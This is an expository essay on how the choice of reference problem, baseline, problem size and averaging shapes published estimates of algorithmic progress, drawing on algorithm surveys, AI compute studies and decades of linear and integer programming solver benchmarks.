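# How the choice of benchmark problem distorts estimates of algorithmic progress

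## What an algorithmic speedup is and what must be held fixed

An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure for solving a problem. Most problems can be solved by more than one algorithm, and some algorithms take far more steps than others. In the maximum subarray problem, for instance, the task is to find the unbroken stretch with the largest sum in a list of positive and negative numbers. Ulf Grenander posed it in 1977 with a brute-force solution whose number of steps grows as the cube of the list's length, so a list of a thousand numbers takes on the order of a billion steps. Grenander soon found a faster algorithm, Shamos found one faster still, and in 1982 Kadane found one whose number of steps grows only in proportion to the length, so the same list takes on the order of a thousand steps. None of these improvements required a better computer. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and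 Thompson, 2021) recounts this history in a survey of 113 families of algorithms.

Programs get faster through both better machines and better algorithms. The hardware speedup is the factor by which newer machines run the same program faster. The algorithmic speedup is the factor by which a newer algorithm reduces the computation needed to reach the same result on the same hardware. The total speedup is the product of the two. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) measures progress in software for linear programming, which means finding the best plan when the objective and the limits are all weighted sums of the quantities being chosen. It estimates that over about twenty years computers became 20 times faster at this work and the algorithms nine times, for a total of 180.

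Forecasters care about the algorithmic factor because, as the research organisation Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, points out, fast algorithmic progress would let developers build very capable AI with much less computation, and so sooner. Lawmakers care because some rules single out AI models by the computation used to train them. As algorithms improve, developers need less hardware to reach the same capability. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that monitors therefore have to watch more and more computing power.

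Sherry and Thompson define algorithmic speedup as the number of steps the old algorithm takes on a problem of a given size, divided by the number the new one takes. In practice, researchers often run two programs on one machine and divide the running times, but that ratio also depends on how well the programmers optimized the code. It therefore combines gains from software and algorithms, which a well-known scheme, repeated in *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026), treats as separate sources of progress alongside hardware.

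### Less work for the same result, or a better result for the same work

Many problems have no single correct answer that marks when a computation is finished. An image classifier, for example, is right some percentage of the time, and more computation usually raises that percentage. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) write this as p = f(b), where b is the amount of computation spent on training, p is the resulting performance, and f represents the quality of the algorithms. Better algorithms raise f(b) for every b, which moves the curve up or, equivalently, to the left on a graph with computation on the horizontal axis.

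An algorithmic improvement can therefore be measured as less computation for the same performance or as better performance for the same computation. Pilz and colleagues call these the access effect and the performance effect, though they define both by money spent on computation, which combines the effects of cheaper chips and better algorithms. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures algorithmic improvement both ways for language models. To measure the reduction in computation, the researchers looked for later models that matched an earlier model's ability with less training computation. To measure the gain in performance, they gathered later models whose training computation was within a factor of √2 of a reference amount and tracked how much ability rose.

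"Algorithmic speedup" normally refers to the reduction in computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, because that reduction is a plain ratio. Gains in accuracy are harder to compare. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) gives the example of going from 89% to 94% and from 94.99% to 99.99%. Both are gains of five points, but the error rate falls by less than half in the first case and about five-hundredfold in the second. A factor of two in FLOP (single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers, the usual unit for training computation) at least means the same thing at any starting point.

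A further difficulty in AI is that researchers usually cannot observe algorithmic progress in isolation. Instead, they estimate how much of a rise in capability the extra computation explains and attribute the rest to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to how economists infer technical progress from growth that added inputs do not explain. Any error in the assumed effect of computation carries over to the estimate of algorithmic progress.

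### Two methods whose costs cross

Suppose an old method solves a problem of size n in n² steps and a new one does it in 100n steps. The speedup is n² divided by 100n, which is n/100.

| Problem size n | Old method (n² steps) | New method (100n steps) | Algorithmic speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 0.1 (ten times slower) |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 (a tie) |
| 10,000 | 100 million | 1 million | 100 |
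| 1,000,000 | 1 trillion | 100 million | 10,000 |

The new method is slower than the old one below n = 100 and 10,000 times faster at n = 1,000,000. All four rows are correct because the speedup depends on the problem's size, so a single figure gives the speedup at only one size.

Measuring the gain in problem size on a fixed computing budget gives yet another number for the same improvement. With 100 million steps, the old method can handle a problem of size 10,000 and the new one a problem of size 1,000,000, a hundredfold gain. Sherry and Thompson considered measuring progress this way but decided against it because they would have had to assume how much computing power people had.

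Real algorithms do cross like this. The multiplier 100 in 100n is called a leading constant, and it can be large enough to make a method that looks better on paper impractical. Sherry and Thompson give the example of the 1990 Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm for multiplying matrices. To their knowledge, nobody has implemented it or its successors, because the constants are so large. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, suspect that something similar happens in machine learning, where a design that does poorly in small models may do better than its rivals once models and datasets grow. Forecasters nevertheless often multiply a developer's computation by one speedup figure and call the product "effective compute". The economic model *GATE* (2025) does so and acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic advances to a single dimension.

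### The choices behind a published figure

Problem size is one part of the choice of reference problem, which is the problem or set of problems used to compare the two algorithms. In 2010 a council of scientific advisers told the US President that in many areas better algorithms had improved performance far more than faster processors had. The council cited a 43,000-fold algorithmic speedup in linear solvers. Sherry and Thompson object that the evidence came only from linear solvers, which may not be typical.

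A measurement also needs a performance target that both algorithms must reach. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that algorithms look unimportant when the target is easy, since extra computation soon brings an old model up to it, and all-important when the target is hard, since the old model might need an arbitrarily large amount of computation to reach it. Time limits cause the same problem in tests of solvers. If the tester stops the old program before it finishes, its full running time is unknown, and the measured speedup depends on the value the tester records instead.

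A measured speedup also depends on the baseline, meaning the older algorithm and its year. Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet, a 2012 neural network that sorts photographs into categories, and found that by 2019 a newer network could match its accuracy with 44 times less computation. AlexNet's training went through the photographs 90 times, but after 62 passes the network had already reached 78.8% on their accuracy measure, against a final 79.1%. Had its makers stopped there, the measured speedup would have been 30, about a third lower. Switching to a different baseline can change the result far more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that one series of increasingly large language models improves by about 63% a year against an old design but not at all against a newer one, because some improvements help more at larger training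 scales.

When a speedup is measured on more than one reference problem, the result depends on how the measurements are averaged. Suppose the old program takes 1,000 seconds on problem A and 1 second on problem B, while the new one takes 100 seconds on A and 10 on B. The speedups are 10 and 0.1, and their ordinary average is 5.05, so the new program looks five times faster. But if we divide the new times by the old ones instead, the ratios are 0.1 and 10, the average is again 5.05, and the old program looks five times faster. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n ratios, is 1 in both directions, and *How not to lie with statistics*, a paper on summarising benchmark results, recommends it for this kind of ratio. Total running time is another sensible measure. A user who runs both problems once waits 110 seconds instead of 1,001, a ninefold gain that comes from problem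 A.

### From a total factor to a yearly one

A speedup also depends on the span of years chosen. To compare a speedup over seven years with one over twenty, researchers convert each to a yearly rate. If the total speedup is a factor of S over t years, the yearly factor is S to the power 1/t. The halving time, which is how long the computation needed for a fixed target takes to fall by half, is t divided by the base-2 logarithm of S.

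Hernandez and Brown report a 44-fold gain over seven years, which means the computation needed shrank by a factor of about 1.72 each year (the seventh root of 44). It also means about 5.46 halvings (the base-2 logarithm of 44) in 84 months, or one every 15.4 months, which they report as 16. Conversely, a halving time of 8 months means 1.5 halvings a year, or a gain of about 2.8-fold a year (2 to the power 1.5). The same progress can sound more or less impressive depending on which form is used. Koch and colleagues describe a 50-fold algorithmic speedup over twenty years in one branch of their field as 22% a year, and both figures are right.

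Converting a speedup to an annual rate assumes steady progress, but algorithms seldom improve steadily. For a list of a million numbers, improvements to the maximum subarray problem between 1977 and 1982 gave a total speedup of a factor of a trillion, or about 250 a year. Averaged over 1977 to 2021, the same speedup is a factor of 1.9 a year, and from 1982 to 2021 there is no progress. Very short spans can distort the rate even more. The language model GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly, with around five times less training computation. Compounded over twelve months, that is a factor of 244 million a year, which Epoch AI calculates only to show how the method can go wrong.

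### Why the two speedups do not come apart cleanly

Holding hardware fixed means running both algorithms on one machine, but it is hard to find a machine that suits both. Koch and colleagues found that programs from around 2001 cannot make full use of a modern processor, while modern programs will not start on a computer of that age. The older programs can address only 4 gigabytes of memory, however much the machine has. The hardware speedup, like the algorithmic one, also varied by problem. When they ran one unchanged program on a Pentium-III and on a processor from about two decades later, the newer chip was 21 times faster on average, but the factor ranged from 16 to nearly 47 across 33 problems.

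Memory can decide whether a method is usable. In 2008 researchers published a linear program with about 29 million unknowns. The simplex algorithm was unsuited to it, and the alternative, the barrier method, needed around 256 gigabytes of memory, which few people then had. Christian Bliek first solved it in 2009, in a run of 139 days that kept part of the data outside main memory. With later software and a machine with 2 terabytes of memory, it takes 16.5 hours. No one can say how much of this 200-fold speedup belongs to the algorithm, because a lack of memory slowed the earlier run.

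Programmers design algorithms around new hardware features, and the demands of modern algorithms can in turn guide chip designers, as Fichte, Hecher and Szeider note in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020). They compared old and new programs for deciding whether a logical formula can be true, running the new ones on twenty-year-old computers and the old ones on new computers.

The invented methods from the table show that the split of credit between hardware and the algorithm can depend on which is changed first. Suppose the old machine has a budget of 10,000 steps and the new machine has 100 million. On the old machine, both methods reach size 100. On the new machine, the old method reaches size 10,000 and the new one reaches 1,000,000. Upgrading the machine first credits hardware and the algorithm with a factor of 100 each. Changing the method first credits the algorithm with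 no gain and hardware with the full factor of 10,000.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed an experiment to show this gap in chess programs. One match would measure how little computation a modern program needs to beat an old one running on hardware from its own time. A second would measure how much computation the old program needs to beat the modern one running on modern hardware. Christiano expected the usual estimates to fall between the two answers. For the invented methods, those answers are 1 and 10,000.

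Erdil and Besiroglu faced the same problem when dividing credit among algorithms, computation and data. They used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each change's contribution over every order in which the changes could have happened. Applied to the invented methods on a multiplicative scale, this rule gives a factor of 10 for the algorithm and 1,000 for hardware. Someone running the two methods on the two machines would observe neither factor.

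## Problem size and measured speedup across many algorithms

Researchers can compare step counts without running any programs, so they can apply the method to hundreds of algorithms. Computer scientists usually describe an algorithm by its growth rate, written in "big O" notation. An algorithm that takes 0.5(n² + n) steps on an input of size n is O(n²), because n² is much larger than n when n is large, and the multiplier 0.5 doesn't affect the growth rate.

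When a new algorithm's running time grows more slowly with problem size than the old one's, the speedup increases with problem size. For nearest-neighbour search, which finds the stored item closest to a given one, Sherry and Thompson estimate a speedup of 15 times for a hundred items and about 4 million times for a hundred million items.

The yearly rate also rises with n, though more slowly than the total speedup. If researchers take 40 years to get from an n² algorithm to one that needs n steps, the speedup is n, or 19% a year for inputs of a thousand, 41% for a million and 68% for a billion. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of Sherry and Thompson's survey, gives a 50,000-fold improvement in hardware from 1978 to 2017, or about 32% a year. The same algorithmic progress is therefore slower than hardware progress for inputs of a thousand and faster for inputs of a million.

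### How Sherry and Thompson built their survey

Sherry and Thompson used the course syllabi of 20 leading computer science programmes to identify 11 subfields, including cryptography, databases and robotics. They picked one textbook per subfield for each decade since the 1960s, 57 in all because some subfields had no early textbooks. They included a problem if a textbook discussed it and at least one research paper addressed it, which excluded classroom puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. They grouped all the algorithms that solve the same problem into a family. Using 1,137 research papers, they assembled 113 families with about eight algorithms each.

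Sherry and Thompson counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case running time grew more slowly with problem size. They gave no credit for spreading the same work over more processors or for saving memory. By that test, algorithm families had an average of 1.44 improvements after their first algorithm. The study included only problems with exact answers, which excludes chess ratings, image recognition and most of what people now call AI.

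To score a family, they divided the step count of its first algorithm by that of its best one at a chosen n, and converted the ratio to a yearly rate. They ignored years before 1940 so that algorithms known to the ancient Greeks would not pull the rates towards zero. They also set the improvement to zero whenever a family moved from one exponential algorithm to another. Going from 2²ⁿ steps to 2ⁿ at n = 1 billion is an enormous speedup, but neither algorithm would ever finish. The rule makes sense at that size, but at n = 40 a machine doing a billion steps a second would finish the 2ⁿ algorithm in about 18 minutes and the 2²ⁿ one in 38 million years.

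Sherry and Thompson could calculate rates for 110 of the families:

| Problem size n | Median family's improvement per year | Families that improved faster than hardware |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 6% | 18% |
| 1 million | 15% | 30% |
| 1 billion | 28% | 43% |

Progress in the median algorithm family overtakes hardware progress only at a problem size of n = 1.06 trillion. The same data can therefore support the claim that algorithms lag behind hardware or that they outpace it, depending on the n chosen.

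Improvement rates also vary widely around the medians. Just under half the families showed little or no improvement even at a problem size of a billion, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year. The families in the fast group went from exponential to polynomial step counts, such as n² or n³. One example is building optimal binary search trees, which arrange items so that a program finds the popular ones quickly. The naive method takes exponential time. Donald Knuth reduced this to n³ in 1971, and Hu and Tucker reached n log n the same year, where log n is the number of times n can be halved before it reaches 1. This variation supports Sherry and Thompson's objection to judging all algorithms by linear solvers.

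The results do not seem to depend on how algorithms are grouped into families. In the draft, which divided the field into 128 families, 17%, 30% and 45% of them improved faster than hardware at the three sizes. But both versions rely on the same textbooks and weight every family equally, regardless of how much computing time it uses worldwide.

A family of algorithms may also have improved little because it had little room to improve. *How fast are algorithms reducing the demands on memory?* (Rome, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that 64% of surveyed algorithms already match a proven lower limit on their growth rate. A family whose first published algorithm is optimal will always show zero improvement. The paper's own survey, which covered memory use, found that nearly 80% of 118 families had not improved at all since their first algorithm. The families that did improve mostly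 outpaced the speed of access to memory chips, which is easier to beat because it has risen only about 3% a year since 2000.

### Worst cases and dropped constants

Sherry and Thompson count worst-case steps because this requires no assumption about which inputs are typical and because papers report that figure most often. The worst case can be a poor guide to practice. Quicksort usually needs about n log n steps, but its worst case grows as n², the same as bubble sort's. A programmer who switched from bubble sort to quicksort would see a large gain on most long lists, yet the survey's method would record no improvement.

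Sherry and Thompson tested the effect of dropping constant factors. Only 11% of the papers state a full step count, so the two derived counts from the published descriptions for the first and last algorithms in 65% of families. Counting sort, for example, is O(n), but its four loops take 4n steps. At n = 1 million, the improvements with constants included were nearly identical to those without them. Sherry and Thompson concede that the remaining families may differ, since the steps of a complicated algorithm are harder to count and its constant is more likely to be large.

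An algorithm that is faster in theory can be slower in practice, even on large problems. Dijkstra's 1959 algorithm finds the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others. On a sparse network of n points, it takes on the order of n log n steps. In 2025 Duan and colleagues published an algorithm that takes on the order of n (log n)^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, the speedup would be the cube root of log n, which is about 2.9 for a network of 33 million points. Castro, Clementino and de Freitas (2025) tested both algorithms on random networks of that size in *Implementation and Experimental Analysis of the Duan et al. (2025) Algorithm*. The new algorithm took 84 seconds and Dijkstra's took 22.

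Castro and colleagues also calculated when the new algorithm would overtake Dijkstra's. If its constant factor is five times Dijkstra's, it is faster only on networks of more than about 10³⁸ points, and they estimate that their own worst-case version would need far more than 10⁶⁷. Theorists are still lowering the growth rate. *A Faster Undirected Single-Source Shortest Path Algorithm* (2026) improves on the best earlier result for networks whose links run both ways, by a factor of roughly 1.2 at a billion points, ignoring constants.

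Constants matter most when the growth rate has barely changed, as here. For a family that went from n² to n, a constant five times larger makes little difference at n = 1 million. The survey's broad picture is therefore probably right, but its small positive rates are less reliable.

### Allowing approximate answers

For many purposes a nearly optimal answer is good enough. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. Researchers needed 136 years of processor time to solve one instance with 85,900 stops exactly. An approximate algorithm whose steps grow as n³ can handle 100,000 stops in minutes, and it guarantees a route at most 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Measured progress on the problem therefore depends on whether a route up to 50% too long counts as a solution.

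*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* extends the survey to approximation algorithms. Jeffery Li, Jayson Lynch and their colleagues collected 332 of them and, for each of 118 problems, compared the best one with the best exact algorithm. They made the comparisons at three problem sizes, from a thousand to a billion, and four error tolerances, from 0.1 to any reasonable error.

Approximation gave about a fifth of the problems a better growth rate. The share solvable in linear time rose from 35% to 43%, and between a quarter and a third of the hardest problems, for which only exponential exact algorithms are known, became approximately solvable in polynomial time. But for 85–90% of problems, approximation brought no noticeable yearly gain at any size or tolerance. Changing the size or the tolerance moved only about a tenth of the problems to a different speed category, a much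 weaker effect than problem size had among exact algorithms. This is because approximation tends to bring either almost no gain or a jump from exponential to polynomial time, which is enormous even at n = 1,000.

The researchers are somewhat sceptical that neural networks will learn good approximations for most tasks, because few classical problems have approximation algorithms with guarantees. This inference is weaker than the data behind it. Sixty of the 118 problems have no approximation algorithm, in some cases only because too few researchers were interested. Guarantees also cover the worst input, so a program without one can still be useful if it does well on the inputs people actually have.

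### Grace's six domains

Eight years before Sherry and Thompson's survey, Grace (2013) examined progress in several fields in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She wanted to know how quickly an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on algorithms that it could improve itself. She reasoned that if algorithms reliably become twice as good in half a year to five years, a takeoff driven by this self-improvement might last about that long.

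Katja Grace's "Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" covers SAT solving (deciding whether a logical formula can be true), game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulations, operations research and machine learning. She used whatever records existed: results from three SAT competitions, rating lists for chess programs, the ratings of Go programs on a public server, factoring records, charts from other people's talks and reports, and scores from speech, translation and vision contests. Her main finding was that algorithmic gains had been roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains.

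That range is a summary judgement, and several domains do not fit it. Grace gave a rough split between hardware and algorithms only for chess, Go and the physics simulations, at about half each. SAT solvers needed around 10% less time each year, which on a logarithmic scale is perhaps a third of a 32% hardware pace. Some solvers for mixed integer programming (planning problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers) doubled in speed every year, two and a half times the hardware pace. In factoring, the record grew from about 20 digits in the 1970s to 222, but the processor time spent had also risen about ten-thousandfold since 1990, and Grace could not tell how much of the progress came from hardware. In machine learning she found mostly shrinking gains in percentage accuracy.

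Grace advised readers to treat many of the figures as optimistic, and to trust competitions over examples chosen afterwards. The physics chart came from a report arguing for more investment in large simulations, and she thought its examples were probably picked to show progress. The mixed integer programming problems drew attention because solvers had improved on them. In SAT, where this kind of selection could be checked, a retrospective collection assembled to illustrate fast progress showed much faster gains than the competitions did. Some records were also muddled. One chess rating list moved to faster computers when it added a much stronger program.

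Four years later, AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017), a reference page for people forecasting AI, still repeated her range "with low confidence" and noted that nobody had updated the underlying points since 2013.

### Why the share due to algorithms depends on the model

Grace credited software with any progress that hardware did not explain, so an error in the assumed effect of hardware causes an error in her estimates of software progress. In chess, one published estimate of hardware's effect implies that software made no progress between 1978 and 1989, which she found implausible.

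In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected data on performance and computing power for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. They fitted a model in which each tenfold increase in computing power adds a fixed amount of performance. In chess, a tenfold increase went with a gain of 242 points on the Elo scale, on which the gap between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's chance of winning. They report that computing power explains 49–94% of the variation in performance, and conclude that in most of these fields it has mattered at least as much as everything else combined.

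The percentages are R² values, which measure how closely the data points fit the line, not how much of the improvement came from computing power. Suppose a game program gains 20 points a year from faster hardware and 20 from better algorithms, while its computing power grows tenfold every five years. Its ratings, plotted against computing power, fall exactly on a line that rises 200 points per tenfold increase. R² is 100%, yet half the gain came from algorithms, and a tenfold increase in computing power alone adds only 100 points.

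The difference appears in real data on Go. Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 246 points, and that the computing power used by Go programs grew by 95% a year. Together these imply a gain of about 71 points a year. Actual progress averaged 84 points a year, although that average starts in the 1970s and the computing data start in 1990. By this arithmetic, computing power accounts for about 85% of the gain, while the R² is 49%. Neither figure isolates the effect of algorithms, because algorithms improved over the same years and the fitted slope includes part of their effect. Thompson and colleagues partly acknowledge this when they write that computing power's contribution implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

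They defend a causal interpretation by pointing out that engineers in these fields run controlled tests before buying bigger machines, and that organisations have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the results. This is good evidence that computing power helps, but it does not show that the fitted slope measures how much it helps.

Thompson and colleagues also fitted the data in two other ways. One replaces performance with its logarithm. The other, called first differences, asks whether a jump in computing power from one observation to the next goes with a jump in performance, which guards against mistaking two rising trends for cause and effect. The R² values change a great deal:

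| Field | Performance against log computing power | Log performance against log computing power | First differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| Go | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Protein folding | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Weather, three days ahead | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.37 |
| Weather, seven days ahead | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.03 |

The protein figures are based on five systems and the four differences between them. As Thompson and colleagues say, first differences are a harsh test because programmers may need years to exploit a new machine. The 0.03 for chess therefore does not mean that hardware hardly mattered, nor does the 0.88 mean that algorithms hardly mattered.

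One way to improve these estimates is to give algorithms their own term in the model. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* describes how Erdil and Besiroglu fitted such a model to about a hundred image classifiers before dividing up the credit for progress. The shares still depend on the formula that links algorithms, computing power and data to accuracy, but the formula is explicit, so other researchers can alter it and see how much the shares change.

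## Single models, test sets and time limits in linear and integer programming

Published algorithmic speedups range from 2.3-fold to 43,000-fold for linear programming, and from about 5-fold to over a million-fold for integer programming. Most of the spread comes from the choice of test problems, the years compared and the treatment of problems that the old solver never finished. Linear programming should still be the easiest place to measure algorithmic speedup, because companies have sold solvers for decades and testers can run old and new versions on the same computer, without having to estimate how much of the gain came from hardware.

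### Simplex, barrier and branch-and-bound

In a linear program (LP), the variables are the quantities to be chosen and the constraints are the limits on them. In a diet problem, for example, the variables are the amounts of each food, the objective is to minimize the total cost, and each constraint requires enough of one nutrient. Robert Bixby, who co-founded the companies behind the solvers CPLEX and Gurobi, ran most of the comparisons that other people quote. In *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation*, Bixby (2012) recounts that the first non-trivial LP solved with the simplex algorithm was a diet problem with 77 variables, which took 120 person-days.

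With three variables, the constraints enclose a solid with flat faces, and at least one of its corners is a best solution. George Dantzig's simplex algorithm of 1947, the primal version, starts at a corner and keeps moving to a better neighbouring corner until there is none. The dual version works from outside the solid. It keeps a point whose objective is at least as good as the best achievable value, and repairs violated constraints until the point satisfies them all.

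Barrier methods, which spread after a 1984 paper by Narendra Karmarkar, move through the interior of the feasible region. They take few steps, but each one requires solving a large system of equations. *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) notes that the number of steps grows very slowly with problem size, and that the versions with the best worst-case guarantees are somewhat slower in practice than those with slightly weaker guarantees.

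A mixed-integer linear program (MILP) is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers, such as the number of aircraft an airline assigns to a route. Linderoth and Lodi describe in *MILP Software* how branch-and-bound handles this. The solver first ignores the whole-number requirement and solves the LP. If a variable that must be whole comes out as 3.5, the solver creates two new problems, one requiring it to be at most 3 and the other at least 4, and solves the LP for each. Repeating this produces a tree of LPs, each called a node. The solver discards a node when its LP solution is no better than the best whole-number solution so far. Modern solvers also add cutting planes, which are constraints that exclude a fractional solution without excluding any whole-number one, so the tree needs fewer nodes.

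### One production-planning model

*Designing a Digital Future*, a 2010 report to the US President by his scientific advisers, cites a 43,000-fold algorithmic speedup in a box headed "Progress in Algorithms Beats Moore's Law". Martin Grötschel, an optimisation researcher in Berlin, supplied the example. He said a certain production-planning model would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and algorithms of 1988. In 2003 it took about one minute, which is 43 million times faster. He attributed a factor of about 1,000 to processors and 43,000 to algorithms.

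*Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes a production-planning model with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables. On 13 November 2002, Bixby started CPLEX 1.0, the 1988 version, on a 2-gigahertz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days to solve the model. On the same kind of machine, CPLEX 5.0, from 1997, took 1.5 hours, and CPLEX 9.0, from 2003, took 59.1 seconds, which made it about 43,500 times as fast as CPLEX 1.0.

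The 82-year figure appears to be the product of 29.8 days and the hardware factor of 1,000, which is 29,800 days, or 81.6 years. The presidential report does not explain the figure, so this is an inference from the arithmetic. If it is right, nobody timed a 1988 computer on the model, and such a computer may not have had enough memory to hold it. The factor of 43,000 was measured, using one model on one machine.

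### Why other figures for linear programming are smaller

Bixby found an average algorithmic speedup of 3,300 times across a whole set of models between 1988 and 2004, while hardware became 1,600 times faster. The algorithmic speedup for the production-planning model was thirteen times larger, although the two tests cover almost the same years and both compare versions of one product.

Size explains some of the gap. According to Koch and colleagues' summary of Bixby's *Solving Real-World Linear Programs* (2002), the geometric mean speedup from 1997 to 2001 was 2.3 over 677 models, but over 20 on models with more than 500,000 constraints. The production-planning model is nearly that large, and its solution time fell by a factor of about 91 between the 1997 and 2003 versions of CPLEX alone. Solvers improved most on large models partly because programmers had found much faster ways to do the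 linear algebra when nearly all the numbers in the constraints are zero.

| Reference problem | Years | Algorithmic speedup | Average factor per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One production-planning model | 1988–2003 | 43,500 | 2.0 |
| Average of Bixby's test set | 1988–2004 | 3,300 | 1.7 |
| Average of 677 models | 1997–2001 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Models with over 500,000 constraints | 1997–2001 | over 20 | over 2.1 |
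| Average of 56 models that old and new solvers could both finish | about 2001–2020 | 9 | 1.1 |

The estimated speedup also depends on which methods are compared. Bixby (2022), in *Linear Programming*, explains that the 3,300-fold speedup comes from comparing the primal simplex method with the fastest of the primal, dual and barrier methods for each model. A user who doesn't know in advance which method will be fastest gets a smaller speedup, unless they run all three at once.

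Which method is faster, and by how much, depends on the model. On an airline's fleet-assignment model with 4,420 constraints, CPLEX 3.0 took 27,765 seconds with the primal method and 273 seconds with the best version of the dual method. On a crew-scheduling model with 837 constraints and 1.3 million variables, the primal method takes 93 seconds and the dual takes 416. A test on only one of these models would show the dual method to be either a hundred times faster than the primal or more than four times slower.

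CPLEX 1.0 was also a single product, which grew out of a program Bixby had written for teaching, and it may not have been the best LP solver of 1988. Solvers of that era differed greatly in speed. In a 1986 test on small models, a leading program for personal computers was 166 times slower than IBM's mainframe solver. Its machine was only about 15 times slower, so the software accounted for a factor of about 11. If CPLEX 1.0 trailed the best solver of its day by a similar factor, the field as a whole improved by correspondingly less than a factor of 3,300.

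The last row of the table, from Koch and colleagues, has a much stronger baseline. Their "old" solver is the best of three products from around 2001, picked separately for each model, and by then solvers already had mature dual and barrier methods. Their period also includes a long lull. Bixby wrote in 2012 that the standard LP algorithms had essentially not improved since 2004, and later dated the end of the lull to about 2015, after which simplex methods became roughly three times faster on large models within seven years. An average over 2001–2020 misses most of the arrival of barrier methods and the revival of simplex that followed, both of which are included in an average over 1988–2004.

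Even the ninefold figure probably overstates the new solvers' speedup on everyday LPs, because Koch and colleagues left out models that the old solvers finished in under ten seconds or the new ones in under one. They point out that raising the threshold for excluding easy models increases the measured speedup.

### Linear programming on graphics processors

In 2020, Koch and colleagues knew of no leading solver that used graphics processors (GPUs). GPUs suit calculations on full tables of numbers, but the constraint tables in LPs are mostly zeros. Developers have since got around this with a different algorithm, the primal-dual hybrid gradient method, which researchers at Google turned into a practical LP solver called PDLP. The method mostly multiplies the constraint table by lists of numbers, which a GPU can do quickly even when most entries are zero. COPT, one of the solvers in the 2020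 tests, now offers a GPU version.

The speedup from these solvers depends on the error allowed, which the field could mostly ignore before. On very large models they can beat barrier methods by a wide margin if the user accepts a small error, but they need many more steps to match the usual accuracy of simplex and barrier solvers. The speedup also depends on the machine, because these solvers gain far more from a GPU than the older ones do. There is therefore no longer a natural common computer for comparing old and new solvers.

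The right timing also depends on how the solution will be used. An integer solver needs a corner of the feasible region to start its search tree, but gradient and barrier methods stop near a corner or on a face. The solver then has to run crossover, a clean-up step that is mostly a simplex calculation and is hard to spread over many processors. Bixby included crossover in every barrier timing. Leaving it out produces a larger measured speedup, but one that is of little use to someone solving a MILP.

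### Fifty-fold on the integer problems that both generations solve

For integer programming, Koch and colleagues tested 339 problems from three editions of MIPLIB, a public library of MILPs from industry and research. They ran the old and new solvers on one modern computer and again used the best result from each generation of solvers on each problem. On the 105 problems that both generations solved within 24 hours, the average speedup was about 50-fold. Not all of this speedup is strictly algorithmic, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores and the old ones used one.

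Speedups on individual problems vary widely around the average. Koch and colleagues list nine problems that they solved with old software on an old computer and with new software on a new one. The total speedups range from 33 to 43,725, including a factor of about 20 from hardware. The largest was on a problem for which the old solver worked through 28,354 nodes over 32 hours, while the new one finished at the first node in under three seconds. When both generations of software ran on the same machine, each took about two seconds on a problem called nw04, so the new software gave no speedup there.

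Integer speedups vary more than LP speedups because better cutting planes and simplifications can remove nearly the whole search tree, while LP progress has mostly made each step faster. These techniques also help mainly on problems that used to be hard. Bixby and his colleagues measured an average speedup of 12 on 758 problems between the 1997 and 2002 versions of CPLEX, but an average of 528 on those that had taken the old version more than 27 hours. Achterberg and Wunderling, who extended the comparison to 2012, found a speedup of 4.71 on 2,928 problems and up to 78.6 on hard ones.

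Part of the advantage on hard problems is a selection effect. Listing the same constraints in a different order can change a solver's running time many times over. If a tester picks problems because the old solver was slow on them, the selection includes some on which it was slow only by chance, and the new solver will not be slowed by the same accidents. Koch and colleagues shuffled each problem ten ways and found that the old solvers varied about twice as much as the new ones running on a single core, so this effect could be sizeable. They did not estimate how much of the 528 or the 78.6 it explains.

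Other biases can overstate or understate progress. Vendors tune their solvers on MIPLIB, which favours the new versions. Koch, Achterberg and colleagues (2010) warn in *MIPLIB 2010* that practitioners tend to experiment with models they can already solve, so vendors tune their programs to those. On the other hand, people write models with current solvers in mind, so a library has few models that nobody can yet solve, and a future solver might gain the most on those.

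### Problems the old solvers never finished

The 50-fold figure leaves out most of the progress. The MIPLIB 2017 benchmark set has 240 problems, including 149 that no old solver could solve within a day, even on a modern computer. The new solvers solved 123 of those 149 in under ten minutes each, with a geometric mean time of 104 seconds.

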